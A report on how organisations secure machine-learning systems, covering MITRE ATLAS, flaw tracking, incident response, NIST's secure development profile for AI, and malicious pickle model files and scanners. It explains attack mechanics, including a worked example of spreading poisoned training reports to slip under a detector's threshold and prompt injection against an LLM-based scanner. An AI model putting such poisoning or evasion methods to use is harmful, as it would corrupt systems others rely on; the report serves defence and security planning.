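| Automated tools in the build pipeline | Security tests at each step of the build | Red-teaming tools that a pipeline can run | Check, or a gate if the team sets a pass mark |
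| Red teaming | Independent teams that attack the system | Tools and paid services | Check |
| Transparency centres | Secure sites where outsiders inspect source code | Nothing similar apparent for models | None |
| Tracking and scoring of flaws | CVE numbers and CVSS scores | Some CVE entries; Microsoft's severity table | Written guidance |
| Incident response | Playbooks, for instance for ransomware | Incident-sharing schemes; advice on containing agents | Written guidance |
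| Forensics | Examination of an isolated machine | Advice on which records of an agent's actions to keep | Written guidance |
| Remediation | Regular patches | Advice to keep an earlier model to go back to | Written guidance |

Checks exist mainly for problems that a program can find by attacking a model or reading a file. The gaps in how organisations deal with an attack have narrowed least, and Siva Kumar and colleagues also had the fewest suggestions for them. For forensics, they mostly listed questions, such as whether investigators should collect the model file, the training data, the queries or the hardware.

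### MITRE ATLAS, the repository of attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Each entry describes a technique, names groups known to use it and suggests ways to detect it. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted researchers to add new attacks on machine learning models to it, so that analysts could find these alongside other attacks.

In 2020, Microsoft and MITRE released a separate catalogue with the same layout, the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, with contributions from 11 other organisations. They started it with attacks they had vetted as effective against production systems. Microsoft had found that model stealing was usually a step towards something else. Someone who has copied a spam filter, for example, can try out emails on the copy until one gets through. Attackers also combined these methods with ordinary ones such as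 phishing.

According to MITRE, more organisations joined in 2021 and the matrix became ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It has grown a lot since. The counts below come from MITRE (2021), MITRE's *Updates* (2025), AI testing vendor LatticeFlow's *MITRE / ATLAS* and the training company EC-Council.

| Date | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Mitigations | Case studies |
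|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | Not given | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 26 | 33 |
| Version 5.4.0, 2026 | 84 | 56 | 32 | 42 |
| August 2026 | 170, probably with sub-techniques | | 35 | 57 |

If the 170 does include sub-techniques, the catalogue of attacks grew by about half in the year to August 2026 and the list of mitigations by about a third. The slower growth in mitigations may not be a problem, because one mitigation can work against many techniques. Much of the growth concerns agents. MITRE now labels each technique by the strength of the evidence for it, starting with "feasible" for those that have worked in a research setting. Readers can filter techniques by these labels on the website, and MITRE now publishes releases monthly, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026).

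The mail company can learn from a catalogue that attackers poison training data, but not whether anyone has poisoned its own filter. People have tried to close this gap in several ways. MITRE publishes ATLAS as structured data that other security programs can load, along with an AI agent that answers questions about it. One partner quoted in MITRE's account of the renaming had automated parts of ATLAS with its own open-source tool to assess its critical AI systems continuously. MITRE has also written code that simulates attacks, beginning with prompt injection against a company's chatbot, but in May 2026 Cunningham and Dotter still described its public release as planned. LatticeFlow links security frameworks to pass-or-fail tests, but its ATLAS page has no such tests yet.

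Another approach measures the company instead of the model. *MLSMM* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2023) takes 19 practices from ATLAS and proposes three maturity levels for each. For model hardening (training a model to withstand attacks), a company is at level 1 if it does this ad hoc, level 2 if it has a standard procedure for every model, and level 3 if hardening is part of training by design. The levels are based on a questionnaire, which Jedrzejewski and colleagues had not yet validated with companies.

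ATLAS may be most useful today at the design stage. The software consultancy Thoughtworks rates it "Assess" in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) and recommends it as a shared vocabulary for threat modelling, because teams without one tend to overlook risks or just tick boxes. MITRE has also moved a little closer to the unified catalogue recommended in the 2020 paper by including AI-focused techniques in ATT&CK itself (*Updates*, 2026).

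### Tracking and scoring flaws in models

A flaw in ordinary software usually gets a number in a public database, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). For example, CVE-2020-0674 was a flaw in Internet Explorer with a score of 7.5. Anyone can look up the number and search their machines for the affected versions. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register flaws in models the same way, but did not know how to score them. Organisations also had no way to scan their systems for known model flaws.

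Microsoft mentions two events from 2020 that show why this is difficult. One was the first CVE entry for a machine-learning component in a commercial system. The other was a warning from CERT, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, that attackers could make many current machine-learning systems misclassify inputs at will. The maker of the component in the CVE entry can try to fix it, but CERT's warning applies to a whole way of building models, so users can't search for an affected version or install a patch.

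Scoring has a different problem, because a flaw's severity depends on what a product does with the model's answers. A company can rate flaws in its own products that way, as Microsoft does in its severity table, but the publisher of a freely downloadable model doesn't know where people will use it.

Then someone has to confirm the report. MITRE CTID (2025), the part of MITRE that does research with member companies, planned to produce "verifiable and reproduceable" reports of AI vulnerabilities, but an attack that works only some of the time is hard to confirm. If a prompt injection succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the attempts are independent, an engineer who tries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of never seeing it work and may close the report as mistaken. So a report needs to include the model version, the settings and the number of attempts as well as the attack itself.

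### Incident playbooks

A playbook tells responders what to do during an attack. In Siva Kumar and colleagues' ransomware example, responders first find which other machines are connected to the infected one (the "blast radius"), then take those machines off the network. Both steps are harder with machine learning, because models are closely tied to the systems around them.

Suppose the mail company learns on Friday that messages with the odd phrase are getting through. The blast radius is every model it has trained since Wednesday's batch, plus any other product that relies on the filter's classifications. To contain the attack, staff would stop the nightly training, restore the last model from before Wednesday, find the 300 reports and look for others from the same accounts. Almost all of this depends on earlier preparation, so a playbook won't help much if the company has kept no old models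 or can't match reports to accounts.

Experts still see such playbooks as work to be done. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 people from industry, government and research which projects would do most for AI security. Playbooks came third for cost-effectiveness, and sharing incident reports came second for importance. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues disclose that several of them work for companies that could profit from the recommendations. One such company, the security firm Irregular, sells red teaming, and standards for red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. The disclosure does not single out playbooks or incident sharing, so those two rankings seem a bit more reliable.

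Incident sharing is further along than the playbooks. MITRE CTID (2024) set up a scheme for trusted contributors to exchange anonymised data about real incidents, using STIX, an existing format for information about threats. MITRE has since produced its first "rapid response" report on an AI security incident. A newer proposal reported by SecurityWeek, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, would also cover near misses by AI agents. An alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, backs it, but the guidelines were still a draft open for comments. These schemes could show responders what happened at other organisations, but each company still has to write down who may switch off its own model, including at night.

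### Later surveys and reviews

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2020 interviews with the same organisations. Later studies used different questions and participants, so the results can't be read as a trend.

Serban, van der Blom and colleagues (2021), in *Practices for Engineering Trustworthy Machine Learning Applications*, surveyed teams about 14 practices and got 103 answers, of which 42 were complete enough to use. "Assure application security" was the least adopted practice. The item combines robustness against attacks on models with ordinary measures such as penetration testing, so we can't tell which of them teams neglected. Serban and colleagues suspect that research on adversarial examples was hard to apply, given that attackers had broken all known defences. Teams adopted practices such as explaining decisions to users somewhat more, and Serban and colleagues suggest this is because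 the legislation is more mature.

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) is a larger survey of 139 practitioners. 82% reported knowledge of machine learning, 34.5% of security and 28.7% of attacks on machine learning. These shares may be lower among practitioners in general, because Grosse and colleagues recruited partly through their own contacts and an online community for a tool that tests models against attacks. Some respondents had seen real evasion or poisoning attacks, but they worried more about ordinary security problems. The number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had been exposed to threats or expected to become a target.

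There was also less guidance available than one might expect. In *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) looked for advice on how to fit AI components securely into a larger system. They searched the publications of 20 standards and security bodies, including NIST and MITRE, and selected 42 promising documents, but none had any architectural guidance. From 1,161 academic articles they kept three, all reviews of other work, and drew 16 guidelines from them. Some are useful, such as a switch that turns an AI component's decisions into suggestions for a person to review. Others, such as avoiding several programming languages in one system, are only loosely related to security. The 20 bodies did not include Microsoft or other big vendors, so the lack of architectural guidance in the 42 documents doesn't tell us about guides like the one by Marshall and colleagues.

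The 2025 and 2026 evidence on practitioners' skills is thin. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes awareness as still generally low, but bases this on earlier studies. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, recruited partly at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on models. A background in machine learning made no statistically significant difference, but that result means little with only 12 people. For one of the two questions about a machine-learning background, the p-value was 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

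The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) surveyed a much larger group, which AB magazine puts at 804 executives, academics and public-sector security leaders in 92 countries. The share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before deploying them rose from 37% in the 2025 survey to 64% in 2026, made up of 40% that review them periodically and 24% that assess them once. About a third have no process at all. This is the best sign of progress since 2020, but "assess" can mean anything from a supplier questionnaire to weeks of red teaming, and the leaders were describing their own organisations.

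*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looks at AI agent products instead of asking people. It compares 59 academic papers with 21 agent systems in production. Of these systems, 14 let users write policies, 15 ask for approval while the agent runs and 16 let users limit what the agent can reach. None uses trust labelling (roughly, marking how far to trust each piece of text) or intent anchoring (roughly, tying the agent's actions to what the user asked for), the two kinds of defence that academics study most.

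### Lack of skill, demand or tools

Each of these explanations has some support. In 2020 most organisations said they lacked tools, and hardly any had the skills. But the same paper lists free libraries that organisations can use to attack their own models, including CleverHans and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. An organisation that cared enough could have given an engineer a few months to learn one, but only 6 of the 28 were ready to assign anyone.

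Lack of demand therefore seems the best explanation for the first few years. It fits the finding by Grosse and colleagues that defences depend on exposure and expected attacks, and the better adoption of practices that the law supports. It also fits the World Economic Forum's figures, since a jump from 37% to 64% in one year is more likely to come from new worry than from a sudden supply of trained people. (The same survey has 54% of organisations naming insufficient knowledge or skills as an obstacle, but that concerns using AI for cyber defence, not securing AI.)

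Skill and demand are hard to separate, though. Grosse and colleagues found that people who knew more about attacks on models were more concerned about them, so some of the lack of demand probably came from a lack of knowledge, including the belief about safe libraries. But some of the indifference may have been justified. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners worried little because outsiders had little access to their models. For example, a factory that uses a model to inspect its own bolts is less exposed to attack than a mail company that trains its model on reports from the public.

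That excuse is weaker for an agent that reads web pages and email, because anyone can supply its input. Weak demand no longer looks like the main problem for agents, since each of the three common protections appears in at least two-thirds of the 21 production systems. But those protections depend on people writing good policies and reading approval requests, and people who see too many requests start approving them without looking. The shortfall now seems to come mostly from a lack of tools that work without constant human attention.

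## NIST's secure development profile for AI models

Tools of that kind would be easier to build if a public standard specified exactly what they should test. The closest thing in the United States is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), which the standards institute NIST wrote for all kinds of software, and its 2024 supplement for AI models. Both are written guidance, and NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how to follow them. This makes them easy to adopt, but some tasks have no definite criterion that a program could use to decide whether they pass.

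### The framework for ordinary software

NIST published the first version of its *Secure Software Development Framework* (SSDF) in 2020 and version 1.1 in February 2022. The SSDF gathers practices that companies and industry groups had already described, including those in Microsoft's SDL, and divides them into four groups. Each practice contains one or more tasks. The US government later based its attestation form for software suppliers on the SSDF.

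| Group | What it could mean for the buffer overflow | Tasks in version 1.1 | New tasks for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the Organization (PO) | Train developers, choose scanners, decide which flaws block a release | 13 | 1 |
| Protect the Software (PS) | Limit who can change the code, let customers confirm that a release is genuine | 4 | 2 |
| Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) | Write a threat model, avoid strcpy, review and test the code | 16 | 3 |
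| Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) | Fix the overflow and look for the same mistake elsewhere | 9 | 0 |

Each task has a number. PO.1.2, for instance, is the second task of the first practice in the "prepare" group. The task is to identify and document all security requirements for the software the organisation develops, and to keep them up to date. Under each task, NIST suggests ways to do it in a list of implementation examples. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), the draft of the next version, gives seven for PO.1.2, including a policy under which gates test for certain classes of flaw and a process for handling exceptions.

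The examples are optional. A company could carry out PO.1.2 by configuring its build to reject calls to strcpy, or by maintaining a document, even if no developer reads it.

### What the AI profile adds

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) is NIST's supplement to the SSDF. NIST calls it a "community profile", meaning a version of the SSDF adapted to a particular use. President Biden requested it in his 2023 executive order on AI. "Dual-use foundation models" are, roughly, large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk. The mail company's spam filter is neither a dual-use foundation model nor generative AI, so strictly speaking it is out of scope, but the tasks on training data apply to it just as well.

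The profile keeps all 42 tasks of version 1.1, changes the wording of three and adds six. It has AI-specific advice for 38 of the resulting 48 tasks.

| New task | Wording or substance | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| PO.5.3 | Continuously monitor software in development environments for suspicious activity and other issues | High |
| PS.1.2 | Protect the data used for training, testing, fine-tuning and aligning "from unauthorized access and modification" | High |
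| PS.1.3 | Give the model's weights and configuration parameters the same protection against "unauthorized access and modification" | High |
| PW.3.1 | Before using any data, look for "signs of data poisoning, bias, homogeneity, and tampering", and reduce the risks where necessary | High |
| PW.3.2 | Keep a record of the provenance of all these data "when known", and list the data whose provenance is unknown | Medium |
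| PW.3.3 | Add adversarial samples to the data for training and testing, so that the model resists attacks better | Medium |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Developers use aligning data to train a model to behave as they want. Provenance is the record of where data came from and who has changed it since.

The response group has no new tasks, even though models are hard to repair. Booth and colleagues put their advice on repair under existing tasks. They advise companies to consider how long a model would take to rebuild and what that would cost, and to decide in advance when to stop using a model or go back to an earlier one.

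A "high" priority means that a task is critically important compared with the others, "medium" that it directly supports the security of model development, and "low" that it is useful but generally no more important than most other tasks. Organisations can change these ratings. The profile rates 21 tasks high, 22 medium and 5 low, so the ratings don't narrow the work down much. They are also sometimes inconsistent. Setting criteria for returning to an earlier model is part of a high-priority task, but archiving each release is rated low, even though the mail company can't restore last week's filter unless it kept a copy.

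Within each task, the profile labels advice R for something an organisation should do, C for something it should consider, and N for a note. For example, it recommends giving people only indirect access to the weights, and it advises organisations to consider preventing all human access to them. For PS.1.3, it recommends keeping weights separate from training data, monitoring their integrity continuously, restricting access, and adding further protections in proportion to the risk. The suggested protections include encryption, digital signatures, computers with no network connection, and approval by several people.

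### Dividing the work between producers and acquirers

Booth and colleagues wrote for model producers, which develop models; system producers, which build software on top of those models; and acquirers, which buy the result. Suppose the mail company adds an assistant that summarises messages, using a language model from an outside supplier, and a hospital subscribes to the service. The supplier is the model producer, the mail company is the system producer and the hospital is the acquirer.

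The table of tasks does not assign duties to any of the three. The acquirer can make an agreement with the producers that specifies who is responsible for each task and how each party will attest that it has done its share. This flexibility makes sense because the split varies. For example, if the mail company fine-tunes the supplier's model on customers' emails, it has its own training data to analyse and protect.

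But even with an agreement, a company can't inspect what it never receives. Under PW.4.4, a high-priority task, the mail company should verify the integrity, provenance and security of the acquired model and its components before use, including any training datasets it acquires. It can scan the model file if the supplier provides one. If the supplier keeps both the model and the training data on its own servers, the mail company can only ask questions about them, and the hospital is even further removed from the supplier. The profile also doesn't cover the deployment and operation of AI systems, so the hospital would need other guidance on running the assistant safely.

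### Which tasks a program could check

To turn a task into a check, somebody has to decide what the program will read and what result counts as a pass. NIST has not sorted its tasks this way. The table below is this report's own attempt, and some of its judgements are debatable.

| Task, shortened | What a program would read | What would count as a pass | Does a tool exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PS.1.3: protect the weights | The access list and the weights file | Only approved accounts have access, and the file has not changed | Yes, for both |
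| PS.2.1: let customers verify a release | The hashes or signatures supplied with the model | Every file matches | Yes |
| PW.8.2: retest a model after retraining | The build pipeline's log | A completed test more recent than the last training run | Yes, most build pipelines can do this |
| PW.3.2: track where data came from | The list of datasets | Each has a source or the label "unknown" | Yes, but it cannot tell whether the stated source is true |
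| PW.3.3: include adversarial samples | The training and test sets | A minimum number of samples, which the company has to choose | Partly; attack libraries can generate samples |
| PW.7.2: scan models for malware and backdoors | The model file | No malicious code; for backdoors, no agreed test | Partly, for malicious code; nothing dependable for backdoors in general |
| PW.5.1: validate prompts and outputs | Every prompt and answer | Nothing that reliably separates an attack from ordinary text | Partly; classifiers catch some attacks |
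| PW.3.1: analyse data for poisoning | The training data | Nothing agreed | Partly; tools can flag unusual records |

A check for the first task could rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. With a modern hash function, changing even one weight gives a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make an altered file that keeps the old one. The mail company could build the gate like this:

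1. When training ends, the build pipeline calculates the hash of the weights file and stores it where the accounts that handle the file cannot change it.
2. Just before deployment, the pipeline calculates the hash again and compares the two.
3. It also reads the list of accounts with access to the file and compares this with an approved list of, say, four engineers and two automated services.
4. If either comparison fails, the pipeline blocks the deployment.

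This covers much of PS.1.3, and the same method works for stored training data under PS.1.2. But the access check will still pass if the company approves all 300 of its engineers, because the company decides who counts as authorised. The checks would also miss an attacker who uses an approved engineer's password to copy the weights without changing them, or one who steals the model through its answers and never touches the file. A matching hash means that the weights are the ones training produced, not that the model is good, so the filter that the spammer corrupted on Wednesday would pass.

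PW.3.1 covers four problems, some of which software can detect. If someone tampers with stored data, its hash changes. Homogeneity, or too little variety, can at least be measured. Poisoning is harder to detect because the bad records may arrive by the same route as the good ones and never change afterwards. Booth and colleagues recommend "appropriate methods" for analysing and altering the data, such as anomaly detection and filtering, and suggest that a person could also review it. They don't specify how suspicious a dataset must look before a company should reject it.

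Suppose the mail company buys a detector that flags 90% of poisoned reports and only 2% of honest ones. On a clean night with 20,000 reports, it flags about 400. On Wednesday, when 300 of the reports are poisoned, it flags about 664 (270 poisoned and 394 honest), so a gate that blocks any batch with more than 500 flags stops the attack. But if the spammer sends 30 reports a night, the total rises only to about 426. Assuming the false alarms are independent, about one clean night in ten would have at least that many flags. After ten nights the spammer has sent all 300 reports, probably without the gate blocking a single batch.

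The company could instead discard every flagged report. It would lose 2% of its honest data and remove about 27 of the 30 poisoned reports each night, which is probably worth it. But the company still wouldn't know whether the remaining data are clean enough. The 90% figure would also have come from tests on known attacks, and a spammer with a new method might get many more reports through. So a program can easily confirm that the company ran an analysis, and it can remove some of the poisoned data, but it can't confirm that none remain.

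### The case for describing outcomes

The lack of pass conditions is deliberate. Booth and colleagues explain in the draft of version 1.2 that the SSDF focuses on the outcomes of practices rather than the tools or techniques for reaching them. Organisations of any size can use the same framework, whether they make office software or factory control systems. A company that already has a good process can keep it, and the wording should last longer because it does not depend on a particular technology.

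This seems right, though incomplete. A ban on strcpy helps a team that writes in C but not one that writes only in Python. Machine learning changes even faster. Rounding a classifier's confidence scores was sensible advice in 2019, but it does nothing for an assistant that returns only text. A task such as "include relevant AI threats in the threat model" applies to both the classifier and the assistant.

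The drawback is that two companies can do very different things and both truthfully say that they followed the SSDF. In the draft, Booth and colleagues say that the practices are clear enough not to leave too much open to interpretation. On the next page they list "sensitive data", "qualified person" and "well-secured" among the terms that each organisation must define for itself. One mail company could meet PW.3.1's requirement to analyse data for signs of poisoning by training an extra model each night to see what the new reports change, while a competitor could meet it by having someone glance at a chart once a month.

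Under task PO.4.1 of NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), each organisation should define its own pass criteria for security checks and track them throughout development. The AI profile gives this task only medium priority. That is odd, because Booth and colleagues also write there that automated tools should ideally do "the vast majority of the work" of securing model development, and such tools can't do much without criteria. The profile has no implementation examples, although NIST is considering them for a future version. For now, readers have the general examples in the SSDF.

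Describing outcomes works well for model weights, because a company can check whether the file has changed. It can't observe whether it has prevented data poisoning, so an assessor has to ask what steps it took. A more prescriptive rule would be better for poisoning, even if it became outdated. For example, NIST could recommend comparing each new model with one trained without the latest data. It could put such rules in a separate document and revise them every year without changing the framework.

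Industry groups have begun to add some detail. CIS and SAFECode (2026) released an updated guide that connects SSDF practices to the documents and records a company could show an assessor, with more material on AI than in the first edition. SAFECode's executive director, Steve Lipner, helped to create Microsoft's SDL. The guide is a step towards evidence that companies follow the practices, but records for an assessor are still far from a check that software must pass before release.

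A customer whose supplier claims to follow the profile could ask for the supplier's own criteria under PO.4.1 and a list of what its secure practices do not cover. Booth and colleagues recommend that organisations keep such a list because they can't track everything about how training data become weights. A supplier that can produce neither has probably done little to implement the profile.

### The joint guidelines and the British code

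In November 2023, before the AI profile appeared, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, with the support of agencies from more than a dozen other countries. The guidelines cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, including the stages that NIST left out. They give general advice without NIST's numbered tasks or priorities, so they are easier for a manager to read but harder to turn into a list of checks.

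The British government followed in January 2025 with a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI. Its 13 principles also cover the end of a system's life, when a company has to dispose of its models and data. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification later that year, and then into a European standard.

The code and the ETSI documents differ from the NIST profile in two ways that matter for tools. They specify who has to act, such as developers or system operators, while NIST leaves this to agreements between companies. They also use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, which makes it clearer when a company has fallen short. But a developer who has to protect training data or test a model before release still has to decide how much protection or testing is enough.

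### Version 1.2 and controls that programs can read

NIST released the draft of SSDF 1.2 on 17 December 2025, in response to an executive order, and took comments until the end of January. The draft adds practices on continuous improvement (PO.6) and reliable updates (PS.4). Under PS.4, producers should test updates before delivering them and preferably let customers control when to install them. That control could matter a lot for rented AI models. If PS.4 applied to the mail company's supplier, the company could keep the old model until it had tested its assistant with the new one.

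NIST planned to publish the final version by 31 March 2026, according to its slides on the update, but missed that date. The draft was still the newest item on NIST's list of SSDF news in mid-April, and NIST's overview page still listed 1.1 as the final version at the end of May. NIST does not appear to have announced a revision of the AI profile, which builds on version 1.1 and so has neither of the new practices.

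Little of this material is in a form that software can load. NIST offers the tables of SSDF 1.1 as a spreadsheet and is considering a machine-readable version of the references that link each task to other standards. It has gone further with SP 800-53, its much larger catalogue of security controls for information systems. Biometric Update's *NIST revision of SP 800-53 highlights rising stakes in patch update security* reports that NIST publishes the revised catalogue in JSON, a common data format, and in OSCAL, a format designed for security controls. Neither SSDF 1.1 nor SP 800-53 is specific to AI.

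The AI version is supposed to come from a set of "overlays", which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular use. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five proposed uses, including language-model assistants, single agents, groups of agents and model development. (The project's name included "Securing AI Systems" until October 2026, when NIST changed it because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The overlays will draw on the 2024 profile. NIST (2025) also raised the idea of mapping the catalogue's controls to the profile's practices for AI developers, if it has the resources.

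Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST first aimed to issue a public draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then moved the target to between April and June 2026. As of NIST's update on 20 October 2026, the project page still offered only a concept paper and an annotated outline. NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 and to wait until then to release the overlays in data formats.

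The outline, NIST (2026), covers predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will need repair or one that screens job applicants. It includes 11 sample controls. For ten of them, NIST adds only prose discussion. For the other, on vulnerability scanning, it also suggests scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals the organisation chooses.

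One of the ten, the control on quality metrics, does describe a gate, since models are "not expected to be deployed unless they meet the organization-defined quality metrics". The mail company's rule against losing more than 0.3 percentage points of accuracy would satisfy this control, but so would a rule that allowed a loss of 10 points. With the overlay in JSON, compliance software could locate this control, identify it as applying to training and deployment, and prompt the company for its metric, but someone at the company would still have to choose the number.

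## Model files: from a written warning to a safe default

The rule "do not load untrusted model files" does not require a company to choose a number. For years it was only a warning, but since early 2025 PyTorch, one of the main frameworks for building models, has enforced much of it unless a developer turns the protection off. Few other pieces of AI security guidance are enforced by default in engineering tools.

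### Why opening a model file can run code

A model file could store only numbers, but developers wanted to save and restore the whole trained model as a Python object, including its layers, settings and the links between them, in one step. Python's pickle module does this for almost any object. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python runs them in order when a program loads the file.

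Most of these instructions are harmless, such as making an empty list or putting a number in it. Others are dangerous because they fetch a Python function by name and run it with inputs from the file. A legitimate model may need this, for example to turn stored bytes back into a grid of weights. But pickle itself places almost no limit on which function a file can name, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer. These commands run during loading, before anyone uses the model. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, that stole credentials or gave an attacker remote control of the machine.

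Pickle is designed to be able to run code when it loads a file, unlike a buffer overflow, which is a programming mistake. A patch can't simply remove this danger, because legitimate models depend on the same instructions that an attack uses.

Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about untrusted pickle files back to 2011, citing Python's own documentation among their sources. Such a warning is weak because it relies on developers to judge which files are untrusted. A developer who downloads a popular model from a well-known company probably trusts it, and can't see from the outside what the file will do.

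### A format without instructions

In September 2022 Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only the values of the weights. The program that loads the file rebuilds the rest of the model from its own code, so the file doesn't need to name any functions. Kellas and colleagues consider the format secure and point to independent audits.

*An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of safetensors adoptions came from Hugging Face's automatic conversion tool rather than from developers changing how they save models. That is a good argument for tools over warnings, but 98.7% of the repositories that used the converter also kept their old PyTorch files, so an older program that loads those files will still open a pickle.

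Two recent studies measured how common pickle still is. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 44.9% contained pickle files, and 4,553 had their models only in that format. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used almost the same download threshold but covered only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of these 10,023 repositories, 929 (9.3%) contained pickle files, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

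The 45% and 9% figures come from different kinds of counts, so they don't show that pickle use fell by that much in a year. The 45% count includes many repositories older than safetensors, and it identified formats by file extension. The 9% count excluded 580 files that had a suspicious extension but turned out not to need pickle. But the gap is so large that new popular models very probably use pickle less than old ones do. The old ones are still online, so companies will keep coming across pickle files for years.

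### Scanners on model-sharing sites

A model scanner reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them. It typically compares the functions they name with a list of dangerous ones, a list of safe ones, or both. Hugging Face runs such a scanner, PickleScan, and shows the result next to the file, but users can ignore it.

Among the pickle files that Qin and colleagues collected, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and 685 had no valid result. The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models, which use a general-purpose Python function that an attacker could also use. The collection consisted of popular models, which may partly explain the absence of malicious files, since such a file is unlikely to reach 1,000 downloads a month before someone removes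 it.

Both research teams also tested scanners on files they knew to be malicious or harmless. Kellas and colleagues used 84 malicious and 252 harmless files, and Qin and colleagues used 92 malicious and 959 harmless files, including most of the earlier set.

| Tool | Tested by | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or refused | Files it could not scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Kellas and colleagues | 10.7% | 6.3% | Not given |
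| ModelTracer | Kellas and colleagues | 47.6% | 0% | Not given |
| ModelScan | Qin and colleagues | 8.4% | 4.9% | 20.7% |
| PickleScan | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 28.7% | 1.7% |
| Fickling | Qin and colleagues | 1.2% | 99.5% | 1.1% |
| DITTO | Qin and colleagues | 0% | 0.7% | 0% |
| PyTorch's restricted loading | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 37.7% | Does not apply |
| PickleBall | Kellas and colleagues | 0% | 20.2% | Does not apply |

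(The text of *PickleBall* says that ModelScan raised no false alarms, but its results table counts 16, which is the 6.3% above.)

The error rates from the second test leave out files that a scanner failed to read, which makes some scanners look better than they are. ModelScan's 8.4% represents seven missed files, so it must have read about 83 of the 92 malicious ones. Including the nine it could not read, ModelScan failed to identify 16 of the 92, or 17%. PickleScan's perfect score also leaves out at least seven malicious files. A company that puts a scanner in its build pipeline should treat "could not scan" as a failure.

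Each team's own tool did best or joint best at stopping malicious files while letting more harmless ones through, so an independent test would be useful. The harmless files in the second test are also unusual, since 685 of the 959 have no valid Hugging Face result, so the false-alarm rates could be quite different for ordinary downloads.

False alarms matter because most files are harmless. Suppose the mail company downloads 200 pickle models a year and one is malicious. At PickleScan's rate, about 57 of the 199 harmless files would set off an alarm, which is more than one a week. Staff who had to approve each flagged file would probably stop looking closely before the malicious one arrived.

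DITTO reduces false alarms by looking at how a file uses a suspicious function. It extracts the relevant steps and asks a language model whether they look like ordinary loading. This takes about four seconds per file instead of a fifth of a second. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge, but made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The method also puts text from an attacker's file into the language model's input, which makes prompt injection possible. In a preliminary test by Qin and colleagues, DITTO still recognised the attack, but they concede that a more sophisticated one might succeed.

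### Rules for the code that loads models

Another kind of check examines the company's own code. TorchFix, a tool for PyTorch programs, finds calls to the loading function torch.load that do not specify whether to use restricted loading. General code scanners such as Bandit and Semgrep can also apply rules against unsafe loading and unpinned downloads. An unpinned download fetches whatever version is current, which may differ from the version that somebody reviewed.

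If the mail company makes its build fail whenever one of these rules finds something, the check becomes a gate. Like the ban on strcpy, it's easy to automate. But it may miss unsafe calls inside installed libraries, since teams usually scan only the code they wrote.

### PyTorch's new default

PyTorch 1.13 introduced restricted loading in November 2022. In this mode, PyTorch loads a file only if every function and class it uses is on a short list intended for restoring weights. This avoids a weakness of scanners that check for known dangerous functions, which miss any that their makers did not think of. The drawback is that restricted loading can also block harmless files. At first, developers had to turn it on by adding `weights_only=True` to their code.

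From version 2.4, PyTorch warned users that this would become the default. The change reached the nightly test builds in late 2024 and version 2.6 in January 2025. PyTorch called it an important security improvement and acknowledged that it would break some existing code. In the announcement, *BC-Breaking Change*, the developer mikaylagawarecki gave the example of a ByteDance intern who had attacked the company's training runs, partly by putting malicious code into saved models. This example supports a safe default better than it supports the old warning, because the victims were loading files from inside their own company, which they had good reason to trust.

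The effect on users depends on what they saved:

- Files that contain only ordinary weights load as before.
- Files with certain other objects, such as NumPy arrays, fail until the developer adds the missing classes to the permitted list. The error message should explain how.
- Files that contain a whole model as a Python object also fail. For these, the announcement tells developers to set weights_only=False.

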